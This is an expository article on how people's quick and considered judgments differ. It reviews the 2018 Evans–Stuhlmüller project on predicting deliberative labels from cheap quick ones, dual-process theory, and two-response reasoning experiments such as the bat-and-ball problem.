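# When quick and considered judgments differ: corrected errors, introduced errors and contested questions

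## Quick judgments, considered judgments and the attempt to predict one from the other

A quick judgment is an answer that a person gives within seconds, without research or discussion. A considered judgment is one given after more time, reasoning, research or discussion, and it may still be wrong. On many questions the two agree. When they differ, the extra thought may have corrected an error or introduced one, or there may be no fact that makes either answer right. Psychologists have long studied such changes of mind. Machine-learning researchers have a more practical interest in them, because developers would often like a system to predict considered judgments, which take more time and money to collect than quick ones and so are scarcer.

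A student looking for a video lecture for a thesis on recent Chinese history might judge one useful after thirty seconds because the speaker is clear and the topic fits. She might then track down the sources, find that many of the claims are false, and change her mind. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar example and adds that a quick look is sometimes enough. The student could reject an inaudible or off-topic lecture, for instance, without checking its claims.

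A considered label (a considered judgment recorded as training data) is expensive because it takes hours of work. Evans and colleagues estimate five hours of fact-checking for one lecture. At that rate, a million labels would take five million hours, or about 2,500 people working full time for a year. An unsigned slide deck about the project, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments (2018)*, gives a lower guess of two hours of expert time, perhaps 100 dollars a label, which still comes to 100 million dollars for a million labels. Quick labels cost almost nothing, because sites such as YouTube and Reddit constantly collect them as clicks, shares and Likes. A recommender system trained only on these learns what appeals to people at first sight.

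Because quick labels are easier to collect than considered ones, a developer might gather many quick labels, add a small number of considered ones, and train a system on both to predict the considered judgment. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page by the research organisation Ought, describes the quick answers as noisy labels for the slow ones. The same approach could be used to predict a doctor's advice after a full examination, a jury's verdict, or a researcher's rating of a paper after a careful reading. Evans and colleagues were also motivated by safety. One plan for keeping very capable AI systems in line with human wishes is to have them decide at every step as a person would, and the team thought this promising only if the system imitates people who have stopped to think. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides for a 2017 workshop, warns that a system optimised for easily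 collected signals may do well by the considered standard at first and then diverge from it. All of this assumes that the considered judgment is worth copying, which is doubtful wherever reflection has introduced the error.

### What counts as quick and what counts as considered

The contrast resembles the distinction psychologists make in dual-process theory between fast, effortless thinking and slower, more laborious thinking. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, dates the theory's prominence to the 1960s. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* later made the names System 1 and System 2 familiar to a general audience. In a passage that Gurevich and Blass (2024) quote in *On logic and generative AI*, Kahneman writes that System 1 "operates automatically and quickly, with little or no effort", while System 2 directs attention to effortful work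 such as complex computation. Some of the early evidence came from Wason's selection task, a puzzle in which people regularly fail to apply logical rules that they can state. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, covers two objections to the theory. Keren and Schul pointed out that the supposed features of each system do not always occur together in experiments, so a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer proposed that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules and differ only in how complex and accessible the rules are.

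Evans and colleagues take no position on the mental process in this dispute. They separate the two judgments by how long a person takes (roughly 30 seconds or less for a quick one) and by whether the person uses outside information. Somebody who does rapid arithmetic for ten seconds has therefore given a quick judgment, however analytical it was. Researchers can easily apply this definition with a clock and a record of searches. However, a time limit measures only the opportunity to think, and a person given six minutes may use only twenty seconds.

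Philosophers were using the phrase "considered judgments" well before this, in another sense. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls used it for moral judgments that people make in conditions where their moral capacities are likely to work without distortion. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the procedure as a filter. A person starts with her spontaneous judgments and drops those that change from one day to the next, those in which she has little confidence, and those she formed while distraught. The rest are her considered judgments. The time she spent on them is not a criterion, so a verdict that a calm person reaches in one second and would repeat next week is both quick and considered in Rawls's sense. A judgment formed in a rage would be filtered out even if it followed five hours of research.

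Reflection also comes at a different stage. In Rawls's method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people work back and forth between considered judgments about cases and the principles that govern them. Considered judgments in this sense are the starting point for reflection, and Rawls allowed any of them to be revised later. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, would remove the filter entirely, because they think the method is stronger if people examine their suspect judgments along with the rest instead of discarding them beforehand. For training data, the relevant considered judgments are those made with time and research.

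### The 2018 project

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, ran the project with Ought. The team needed a dataset in which the same person had given both a quick and a considered answer to the same question, but found none. Collections of film reviews, referees' scores and court verdicts contain only considered judgments, and nobody can tell from a referee's score whether the referee spent ten minutes or two hours on the paper.

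The researchers designed two tasks. In Fermi comparisons, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi and his back-of-the-envelope estimates, people decided whether one quantity was smaller than another without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Some items were easier to get right with a little work. One asked whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is below 15 million. A hurried reader may well say yes, because 15 million is about the right size for Moscow's population alone. A reader who works out the angle (142.5 degrees) finds that the product is over a billion. In the other task, Politifact, people judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. They could search the web, and the researchers treated the verdicts of professional fact-checkers at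 PolitiFact as correct.

People answered with a probability. For a Fermi item, they had 15 seconds to make a quick judgment, another 60 seconds in which they could change it, and then another 180. For a political claim, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The considered judgment came after at most four and a quarter minutes for Fermi items and eight minutes for political claims, far less than the five hours that motivated the project. It was also a revision of an answer the person had already given.

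A pilot study used paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The team struggled to devise a payment scheme that would encourage honest effort and stop workers from entering 50% every time or looking up the Fermi answers, so they recruited volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities for the main study. Evans and colleagues put the total at 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. By their more detailed count, 619 people gave 18,577 judgments on 2,379 Fermi questions, and 594 people gave 7,974 judgments on 1,769 political statements. The median participant in each task answered five questions, which provides very little information about a person's habits.

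The prediction problem has a compact notation. Evans and colleagues write h(q, u, t) for the probability that person u gives on question q at time t, where t is 0 for the quick judgment, 1 for the middle one and 2 for the considered one. A model's prediction is ĥ(q, u, t), and its score is the mean squared error on the considered judgments in a test set T of question-and-person pairs:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(q,u)\in T}\left[h(q,u,2)-\hat{h}(q,u,2)\right]^2$$

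A model scores well under this formula by giving the answer that person u will give to q after thinking, even if that answer is wrong, because the formula doesn't include the true answer.

Participants had given all three answers to each question, so the team hid some to simulate scarce data. The training data kept the considered judgment for 10% of pairs under light masking and 3% under heavy masking. For every judgment in the test set, the team also hid the same person's middle answer, and in 80% of cases the quick one, so that a model could rarely copy its prediction from the person's earlier answers.

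Most of the models were forms of collaborative filtering, the technique that predicts your rating of a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. KNN finds the most similar people, SVD compresses the whole table of ratings into a few hidden dimensions, and the two neural versions learn such dimensions with a neural network. A simpler model, a hierarchical Bayesian regression, pooled all the judgments about a question regardless of who made them. The comparison also included two "clairvoyant" models that had access to the answer key and a model that always predicted 50%. Lower numbers are better.

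| Model | Fermi, unmasked | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy | Politifact, unmasked | Politifact, light | Politifact, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Linear neural | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Neural | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
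| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

SVD and the regression did best among the models without the answer key. The neural models, which the team had expected to do best, hardly improved on a constant guess of 50%. Hiding considered labels hurt performance only moderately. With 3% of them left, the regression kept roughly 70% of its advantage over the 50% guess on political claims and 60% on Fermi questions. This result would support the approach more strongly if the quick and considered answers had differed more, because a quick answer can stand in for a considered one when the two are nearly the same.

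### Predicting the judge and predicting the truth

The clairvoyant model predicted that every person would give the correct answer with full confidence, and it did far worse than the model that always predicted 50%. If a person puts probability p on the correct answer, the clairvoyant prediction has a squared error of (1 − p)² and the 50% prediction has (p − 0.5)², so the clairvoyant model does better only when p is above 0.75. Averaged over the test set, the gap between the two errors equals 0.75 minus the mean of p. The reported errors therefore imply that people, at the end of their time, put on average about 65% on the correct answer for political claims and about 67% for Fermi questions, both below the 75% average at which the two models would do equally well.

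Because the clairvoyant model's predictions are the truth, its error is also the error of people's own judgments against the truth. On political claims, that error was 0.242 after volunteers had up to eight minutes with a search engine, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Knowing the truth still helped. The "clairvoyant mean" model used it only to choose which of two averages to predict, the probability people gave to true statements or the probability they gave to false ones. It had the lowest error on political claims. On Fermi questions, only SVD and the regression did better, and they lost that advantage under heavy masking. Evans and colleagues took this to mean that a model with strong language and reasoning skills could improve on their baselines by working out the answer. Such a model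 would also have to predict how far people's judgments fall short of that answer.

The team thought its dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground for predicting considered judgments from quick ones. Considered judgments were more accurate on average, but by less than the team had hoped. Differences between people were also hard to tell from noise. When the team ranked people by half of their Fermi answers and compared the groups on the other half, it could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally good, which left collaborative filtering few differences to learn from. And with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, no model could learn from the wording which questions people find hard. This last problem was partly a limitation of the time, since the language models the team tried in 2018 overfitted such a small dataset. For future work, the team recommended tasks that need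 more research, where each bit of extra work improves the answer a little, and where people give a richer response than a single probability.

They also suggested using questions without a factual answer, since neither their task definition nor their models require one. For example, someone who reviews a book for a blog weighs its accuracy together with what she personally got out of it. The team had begun a third task, in which researchers judged how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Evans had explained in his 2017 slides that the judgments he ultimately cared about depend on preferences, which are not objectively true or false, and that even the PolitiFact labels were only expert judgments, some of them wrong.

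Evans and colleagues do not say how many answers got worse with time. They report average accuracy and the correlation between quick and considered judgments, which shows answers moving from 50% towards confidence in either direction. The project's code repository, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, holds the questions and the human responses for both tasks, which could be used to make this count, but its documentation does not give one.

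The pilot comes closest. Evans gave Mechanical Turk workers four time limits, up to 320 seconds for Fermi questions and 540 for political claims. The mean of the quickest judgments was right on 59% of Fermi questions and 56% of political claims, and the mean of the slowest was right on 79% and 65%. With more time, squared error tended to fall on Fermi questions but rise on political claims. People judging political claims became somewhat more accurate but much more confident, and the added confidence raised their squared error more than the added accuracy lowered it. Moving from 50% to 90% reduces squared error on average only if such moves go the right way more than 70% of the time. On political claims, 12% of people crossed from one side of 50% to the other in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the last. Evans did not say how many of them crossed away from the truth, so the number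 of right answers that people abandoned remains unknown. FHI announced the report by saying that people answer better in both domains when they have more time, but the political data support this only for the share of claims that the mean judgment got right, not for squared error.

### Later work

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) examines how to divide a fixed budget between cheap, unreliable labels and good ones at ten times the price. When the budget could cover only 64 good labels, buying only cheap ones worked best. When it could cover 1,024 or more, buying only good ones worked best, and between those budgets a mixture did. However, the cheap labels came from a small language model, which may not make the same mistakes as a hurried person. Larger models also needed fewer good labels, which weakens the case for quick labels where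 a model has already learned the answer.

Other researchers have changed what they collect from the judge. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses the time a person takes to choose between two responses. The choice shows which response the person prefers, and the choice divided by the time estimates how strongly they prefer it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has people talk through their values with a system, for about 18 minutes on average in one experiment, before it learns to predict their labels. The resulting models were right 65% of the time, compared with 53% for a baseline, though with nine participants the plausible range for the gain was 4 to 27 percentage points.

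Political scientists measure considered judgment with the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a representative group, give its members information and time to discuss, and survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses such polls as a benchmark for language models' influence on their users' opinions. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) replaced the human participants with language-model agents. They built 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents to a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, and put them through a shortened version of the process. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57.0% at the start to 59.3% after the study materials, and was 59.2% after three days of discussion. The agents'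 starting support ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and with all six models a majority ended up opposed.

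## Three kinds of divergence and how to define them

In the 2018 pilot, Evans counted changes of mind without separating corrected errors from introduced ones. To separate them, let f be a person's quick answer to a question, s their considered answer, and c the correct answer, if there is one. A divergence is any case where f ≠ s, and three kinds matter most here.

| Kind | Condition | Example |
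|---|---|---|
| Corrected error | f ≠ c and s = c | You overtake the runner in second place. Which place are you in now? "First", then "second". |
| Introduced error | f = c and s ≠ c | Is 97 a prime number? "Yes", then, after a slip in long division, "no". |
| Genuine contest | f ≠ s, and there is no c | Which tastes better, vanilla or chocolate? "Vanilla", then "chocolate". |

Philosophers disagree about which questions, beyond simple matters of taste, have no correct answer. A question that does have one has a standard of correctness, which is whatever makes an answer right or wrong regardless of how long the judge thought. In the runner example, the standard is the order of the people in the race. In many reasoning experiments, it is a rule of logic or probability that the researcher chose, and other researchers may object to that choice.

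Stupple and Ball (2023), in *Explaining normative–deliberative gaps is essential to dual-process theorizing*, give the example of Wason's selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people choose wrongly by Wason's logical standard. Oaksford and Chater proposed judging the choices by how much information they are expected to yield, and the most common choices do well by that standard. Someone who switches from the common choice to the logical one has corrected an error by Wason's standard but introduced one by Oaksford and Chater's, so a researcher has to name the standard before classifying any change.

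When answers are probabilities, researchers must also decide which changes to count. A person who moves from 60% to 80% on a true statement stays on the same side, but her squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04. Researchers can count only changes that cross 50%, which fits the definitions above. They can also treat every move towards the truth as a correction, but this includes many small shifts that may be meaningless.

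### Changes that need separate treatment

People sometimes replace one wrong answer with another. In symbols, f ≠ c, s ≠ c and f ≠ s, which is possible only if the question has at least three possible answers. In one well-known puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake, and the question is how long it took to cover half. Many people first think of 24 days, but the right answer is 47. Someone who rejects 24, halves it again and settles on 12 has thought harder and is still wrong. This change neither reaches the right answer nor abandons it, so it needs a separate count. Stupple and Ball report that people who gave unusual wrong answers to this puzzle took longer on average than both those who gave the tempting wrong answer and those who were right. How often such answers occur depends on the test. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph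 and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies with a ten-question verbal test that includes the runner puzzle. Fewer than 2% of the answers in those studies were wrong answers other than the tempting one.

Noise is change that would also appear if a researcher asked the same person again with the same time to think. It occurs when people misread a word, press the wrong key or waver between two answers that seem equally good. The definitions in the table still count these changes as corrected or introduced errors, because each ends on a right or a wrong answer. If a second round of quick answers would be as accurate as the first, noise adds equally to both counts without changing overall accuracy.

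Repetition can also improve answers. Stupple and Ball cite evidence that people come closer to the textbook answer as they see more problems of the same form, even without feedback. They may be picking up patterns without deliberating any more. This improvement isn't random, but it counts as noise under the definition above if it would occur without extra thinking time. A researcher can detect both effects by giving some participants a second quick turn instead of a long one.

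A person may also understand the question differently the second time. Asked whether Canada is bigger than the United States, she may think of population and say no, then think of area and say yes. Both answers are correct for the question she had in mind. If the researcher meant area, the scheme will record a corrected error, although she only changed how she interpreted an ambiguous word. It would be better to treat the two readings as separate questions, each with its own c. But a hurried person who misses half of a clearly worded question has made a mistake, and if she notices it later, she has corrected it.

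In practice it is hard to tell which of these has happened. Stupple and Ball describe a problem of circular reasoning, which they trace to Smedslund. A researcher can infer from an answer that somebody reasoned carefully only by assuming that they understood the task as intended, and can infer that they understood it only by assuming that they reasoned carefully. Asking participants to restate the question would help break this circle.

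New information can mean that the second answer addresses a different question. A doctor who advises against surgery before a scan and for it afterwards may be right both times, because the question was what to do given the evidence available at the time. The correct answer can also change, as when someone asks who holds an office before and after an election. In both cases, f and s need separate correct answers.

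Other questions keep the same correct answer however much a person learns. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* gives an example in which your boss tells you about a new colleague named Sue, and you assume that Sue is a woman until somebody in the office mentions that he is a man. Your change from a reasonable but false answer to a true one is a corrected error by the definition in the table, but it came from a remark and took hardly any thought. Information that people look up for themselves is different, because research is part of what makes a judgment considered. A volunteer in the 2018 project who searched the web and changed her mind about a political claim was still answering the same question.

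### Right after thinking, or right because of it

The definitions in the table depend only on whether each of the two answers is correct, not on what the person did in between. Suppose a man answers yes to a question whose correct answer is no. He gets three more minutes, grows bored, tosses a coin and changes his answer to no. By these definitions he has corrected an error, even though he didn't reach the right answer by reflecting. A definition based on cause would count the change as a correction only if reflection produced the right answer.

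Luck is especially hard to rule out with yes-or-no questions, because changing a wrong answer always gives the right one. If a participant suspects that the researcher is asking again because his first answer was wrong, and switches for that reason, he will correct his answer whenever it was in fact wrong.

One more symbol makes the definition by cause exact. Let r be the answer that the person would have given the second time without any extra thought. Reflection corrected an error if s = c and r ≠ c, and introduced one if s ≠ c and r = c. Nobody can observe both s and r for the same person and occasion, since the person either reflected or didn't. Researchers can randomly give some people time to reflect and others a second quick turn, then compare the two groups' accuracy. This estimates the net effect of reflection, but not how many errors it corrected and how many it introduced, because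 different mixtures of the two can produce the same net effect.

Philosophers draw a similar line between knowledge and lucky true belief. Ernest Sosa compares believing to archery, where a shot can hit the target through skill or a helpful gust of wind. In the 3:16 AM interview *the virtue epistemologist*, he calls an attempt "apt" only if its success shows the person's competence. Pritchard, discussing Sosa's theory, explains that a true belief must be "accurate because adroit" to count as knowledge, a condition the man with the coin didn't meet because he was accurate without skill.

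Experiments suggest that people fairly often answer correctly without reflecting, or reflect and still give the tempting wrong answer. Byrd and colleagues asked 149 people to think aloud while they took the verbal test, and raters noted whether they reconsidered their first response and gave reasons for or against an answer. Most right answers came with signs of reflection and most tempting wrong answers came without them, but between 19% and 31% of responses did not fit this pattern. An earlier conference poster, *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd and Sirota, 2021), reported that 69 to 80% of correct responses involved reflection and 72 to 76% of tempting wrong ones did not.

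Some people were right without reflecting because they had relevant experience. A news release from Stevens Institute of Technology mentions a participant who solved the runner puzzle almost immediately and said they had run track in high school. Others had seen the questions before. Participants said so in about 27% of the recordings in the first study and 17% in the second, and those participants scored much higher. The method is limited because the raters agreed only moderately, people can think without speaking, and a person can reconsider aloud and still reach the right answer by luck.

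An answer is poor evidence of how someone reached it. As *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* points out, an adult remembers that three times ten is thirty, while an eight-year-old may get there by adding ten three times. The same article discusses a proposal that waiting alone can change an answer. On this account, a strong first response weakens if the person doesn't act on it, until a rival response becomes stronger. A participant could then improve by waiting a minute, without working anything out. Whether that counts as reflection depends on how broadly a researcher uses the word. A control group that waits while doing something else would show how much of the change requires thinking about the question.

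Psychologists who study how reflection corrects or introduces mistakes need the definition by cause. So does a developer deciding whether to pay for more thinking time, since a second quick answer might bring the same improvement for less money. But once the labels exist, outcomes matter more. A wrong label can teach a model the wrong answer regardless of how the judge reached it, and anyone sorting labels without an answer key is trying to find the wrong ones. Contested questions have no correct outcome, so a researcher can only ask what caused the change, which might be a new argument, a passing mood or group pressure.

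### A worked example with 1,000 questions

In an invented example, a person answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions quickly and then again after reflection. Of these, 900 have a correct answer and 100 are contested. On the 900, her quick answers are right 630 times (70%) and her considered answers 720 times (80%).

| Questions with a correct answer | Considered answer right | Considered answer wrong | Total |
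|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer right | 580 | 50 | 630 |
| Quick answer wrong | 140 | 130 | 270 |
| Total | 720 | 180 | 900 |

After reflection, she has 90 more right answers, because she corrects 140 errors and introduces 50. She also changes her answer on 40 of the 100 contested questions. Of her 230 changes, 61% correct an error, 22% introduce one and 17% are on contested questions.

Someone who knows only that accuracy rose from 70% to 80% cannot recover these numbers. The same rise would occur if she corrected 90 errors and introduced none, changing 90 of the 900 answers, or if she corrected all 270 of her original errors and introduced 180, changing 450. The difference matters to anyone who can choose between her quick and considered answers. If she introduced no errors, the considered answer is at least as good on every question. With the numbers in the table, someone who always chose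 the better answer would keep the quick one on the 50 questions where reflection introduced an error, and would get 770 right instead of 720.

Noise could also make the numbers misleading. If a second quick round would have turned 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, subtracting these changes leaves 100 corrected errors and 10 introduced ones. The gain is still 90, but there are now ten corrections for each new error, up from fewer than three. The subtraction is rough because reflection might also prevent some of the slips that a second quick answer would contain.

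The pair (f, s) is never enough by itself to identify the kind of change. A change from yes to no is a corrected error if the right answer is no, an introduced error if it is yes, and a contest if there is no right answer. With f and s for all 1,000 questions, an analyst could count the 230 changes but could not divide them into 140 corrected errors, 50 introduced errors and 40 contests. Unchanged answers are ambiguous too, because the 770 questions on which she kept her answer include 130 on which she was wrong both times and 60 that are contested. An analyst needs other evidence, such as the subject of the question or the person's confidence, and that evidence will usually only make one kind more likely than another.

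### Whether more thought makes a better answer

It is tempting to treat every divergence as a corrected error on the ground that the later answer took more thought and must therefore be the better one. Spelled out, the inference has three premises:

1. The considered answer took more thought than the quick one.
2. The question has a correct answer.
3. If a person gives two different answers to such a question, the one that took more thought is correct.

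The first premise is often true, though people do not always use the time they are given. A participant may also get stuck and give an answer she has little confidence in, and Stupple and Ball think response time is then no longer a good guide to deliberation. The second premise is false for every contested question, however much thought people give it. In the example, it is false for 40 of the 230 changes.

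Psychologists have mostly argued about the third premise. Jonathan Evans of the University of Plymouth (not the Evans of the 2018 project) helped to develop dual-process theory and has repeatedly warned against reading it this way. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, say that perhaps the most persistent fallacy about such theories is that intuition causes all bad thinking and reflection always leads to correct answers. They define reflective thinking as thinking that relies on working memory and can consider hypothetical situations separately from what the person takes to be real. They list correct responses only among its typical correlates. They also object to names such as "rational system", which imply without argument that reflective thinking is correct. Evans calls the assumption that intuition produces biases and analysis produces correct reasoning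 "simply wrong" in *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning*, an abstract for a talk.

De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, traces the mistake to the puzzles used to develop the theory. Psychologists designed those puzzles so that a wrong answer would come to mind first. Reflection therefore tended to go with right answers, and readers assumed this was true of reflection in general. He also shows how the mistake spreads to ethics. Some psychologists held that utilitarian judgments (those that favour saving the greater number) come from slow thinking. If slow thinking is always correct, then utilitarian judgments are correct. De Neys rejects both premises. He argues that even if utilitarian judgments always came from slow thinking, we couldn't conclude from this that they were right.

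His counterexample to the third premise comes from arithmetic. Beilock and DeCaro asked people whether problems such as (32 − 8) / 4 leave a remainder. People can do the full calculation, or they can notice that all the numbers are even and guess that there is no remainder. This shortcut gives the right answer here but the wrong one for (10 − 4) / 4. On tests where the shortcut worked, people with lower scores for cognitive capacity did better than people with higher scores, who more often did the full calculation and risked a slip. This is enough to refute the premise, which allows no exceptions. But because the study compared different people, it doesn't establish how often one person abandons a right answer after reasoning further.

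Comparisons across questions can also mislead because people take longer over decisions when the evidence for either side is weak. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) applies this finding to 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans about whether a vehicle should swerve when lives are at stake. It links slower decisions to dilemmas in which the person's inferred principles favoured neither option strongly. A long response time may therefore be a sign that the question was hard. A developer who trusted slow answers more than fast ones would give extra weight to the questions on which people were least sure.

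A weaker version of the third premise is easier to defend: if two answers differ and nothing else is known, the considered one is more likely to be right. This is true of any set of questions on which considered answers are more accurate overall, because corrected errors then outnumber introduced ones. In the invented example, 190 answers change on questions with a correct answer, and the considered answer is right in 140 of those cases (74%) and wrong in the other 50.

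Experimental evidence supports this presumption. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) in which accuracy on a wide range of reasoning problems fell from 62% to 52% when the researchers limited people's opportunity to deliberate. Because the researchers controlled that opportunity, the result is evidence that deliberation itself improves accuracy. Byrd and colleagues found that people who reconsidered more of their responses also gave more correct answers, but this is a correlation, and both may depend on some other ability.

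The strength of the presumption should depend on the setting. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign if it offers useful cues that people have practised using and nobody is trying to exploit those who rely on them. Intuition does fairly well there, so reflection has less to correct. In a hostile environment, the cues are poor or others have arranged them for their own benefit, as advertisers and supermarket designers do. Quick judgments of headlines written to attract clicks seem closer to the hostile case, so the presumption should be stronger for them than for a nurse's first impression of a familiar kind of patient.

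Most of the laboratory evidence comes from problems psychologists designed to make the first answer tempting and wrong. The ten-point difference that Lawson and colleagues found may therefore be larger than the gain from extra thought on ordinary questions. A developer who wants to rely on the presumption would do better to check a sample of quick and considered answers from the same domain against known answers, and count how many changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

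## When reflection corrects a mistake

Psychologists have used a small set of reasoning puzzles to count how often people change a wrong answer to the right one. The most famous is the bat-and-ball problem, one of three in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

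Most people say 10 cents. They seem to subtract $1.00 from $1.10, which would give the right answer if the bat cost $1.00. But the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, and so

$$x + (x + 1) = 1.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2x = 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 0.05$$

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Simple addition is enough to rule out 10 cents, because a bat that costs a dollar more than a 10-cent ball costs $1.10, which brings the total to $1.20 instead of $1.10.

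To correct a first answer of 10 cents, a person must notice that it conflicts with something in the question, hold it back, and work out another. Frederick originally wrote that "catching [the] error is tantamount to solving the problem". *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* quotes this line and objects that the puzzle also takes numerical ability, so a person could catch the error and still be unable to find the right answer.

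Psychologists call the noticing step conflict detection. They test for it with a control version of the puzzle in which the tempting answer is right. If the question says that the bat costs $1.00, rather than $1.00 more than the ball, the ball does cost 10 cents. People who get the original wrong may take longer over it than over the control, or feel less sure of their answer, which suggests that they registered a problem without resolving it. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) cite several studies that found both effects on similar puzzles, but note that other researchers dispute the evidence.

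### Asking the same person twice

Earlier experiments had shown that people with two seconds to judge a logical argument make more mistakes than people with unlimited time, and that right answers to such puzzles take longer than wrong ones. Bago and De Neys point out that neither result shows that anyone thought of the wrong answer first. Those who answered correctly may have reasoned carefully from the start.

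In the two-response experiment, which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011, participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the same problem again and take as long as they like over a final answer. Because participants may deliberate before giving the first answer, Bago and De Neys added two obstacles. The first was a deadline of three seconds after the question appeared. They chose this limit because 52 other people, asked only to read the problems and click on something, took a little under three seconds on average. The second was a memory load. Before each problem, participants memorised a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid, and they had to pick it out again after their quick answer. Holding the pattern in mind uses working memory that deliberation needs.

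The researchers ran four experiments with a total of 419 people. The first used instructions alone, the second used the deadline, the third used the load, and the fourth used the deadline and the load together. Each person solved two types of problem. In a base-rate problem, a person described as "strong" is drawn from a study of 995 engineers and 5 boxers. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour an engineer, which the researchers counted as correct. In a syllogism, participants judged whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For example, "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers" is tempting because the conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises.

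The researchers code each pair of answers with two digits, the quick answer first, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. A corrected error is 01, an introduced error is 10, and 00 and 11 mean that the person was wrong or right both times. Two-response studies of moral dilemmas can't use these codes because they have no answer key. The table gives the share of answer pairs with each code, for problems on which the tempting answer was wrong. The first two rows come from Bago and De Neys. The third comes from Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (*From bias to sound intuiting*, 2021), who gave variants of the bat-and-ball problem to four groups of people. The 10 share in the third row is what remains after subtracting the other three shares from the total.

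| Problem | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 56.7% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 30.0% |
| Syllogisms | 48.1% | 6.0% | 3.6% | 42.3% |
| Bat-and-ball variants, range over four groups | 81–94% | 1–8% | 0–2% | 5–12% |

People rarely changed their answers, but when they did, they corrected more errors than they introduced. On base-rate problems, 151 answers went from wrong to right and 48 from right to wrong, which raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points. On syllogisms, the counts were 88 and 53, a gain of only about 2 points. Some of these changes must be noise, but it is unknown how many because the experiments had no group that answered quickly twice. If noise produced all 48 right-to-wrong changes on base-rate problems and an equal number in the other direction, reflection corrected about 100 errors in roughly 1,500 answers.

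### How many right answers come from correction?

On base-rate problems, 75% of the right final answers had been right the first time, as had 88% on syllogisms. On the classic account, most right final answers should instead have come from overriding a wrong first answer. A researcher who saw only the final accuracy of 40% on base-rate problems, and credited all of it to reflection, would overstate the number of corrections fourfold.

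Lucky guesses could explain some of this, because both tasks offered only two options. Bago and De Neys reply that quick answers were much more accurate on control problems than on tricky ones, which would not happen if everyone guessed. They also found that people tended to show the same pattern from one problem to the next. This consistency is stronger evidence against guessing for base rates, where 60% of people showed one pattern on every tricky problem, than for syllogisms, where only 35% did. Two of the four tricky syllogisms were valid, so a participant who hastily accepted every conclusion would have been right on half of them without any logical insight.

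Boissin and colleagues made lucky guesses unlikely by having people type in their answers to the bat-and-ball variants. Far fewer people were right at once, but answers that were right both times still outnumbered corrected ones in three of the four groups and nearly equalled them in the fourth. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) drew the same conclusion from seven studies of the problem. They suggest that people who are right at once use the extra time to check their answer.

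Andrew Meyer, who has studied the problem with Frederick, is sceptical. According to CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, he points out that participants in these experiments solved several versions of the same puzzle, and that many of the "intuitive" solutions came on later versions. Someone who has worked the problem out once can quickly apply the method again. Meyer also notes that time pressure greatly reduces the number of people who solve it.

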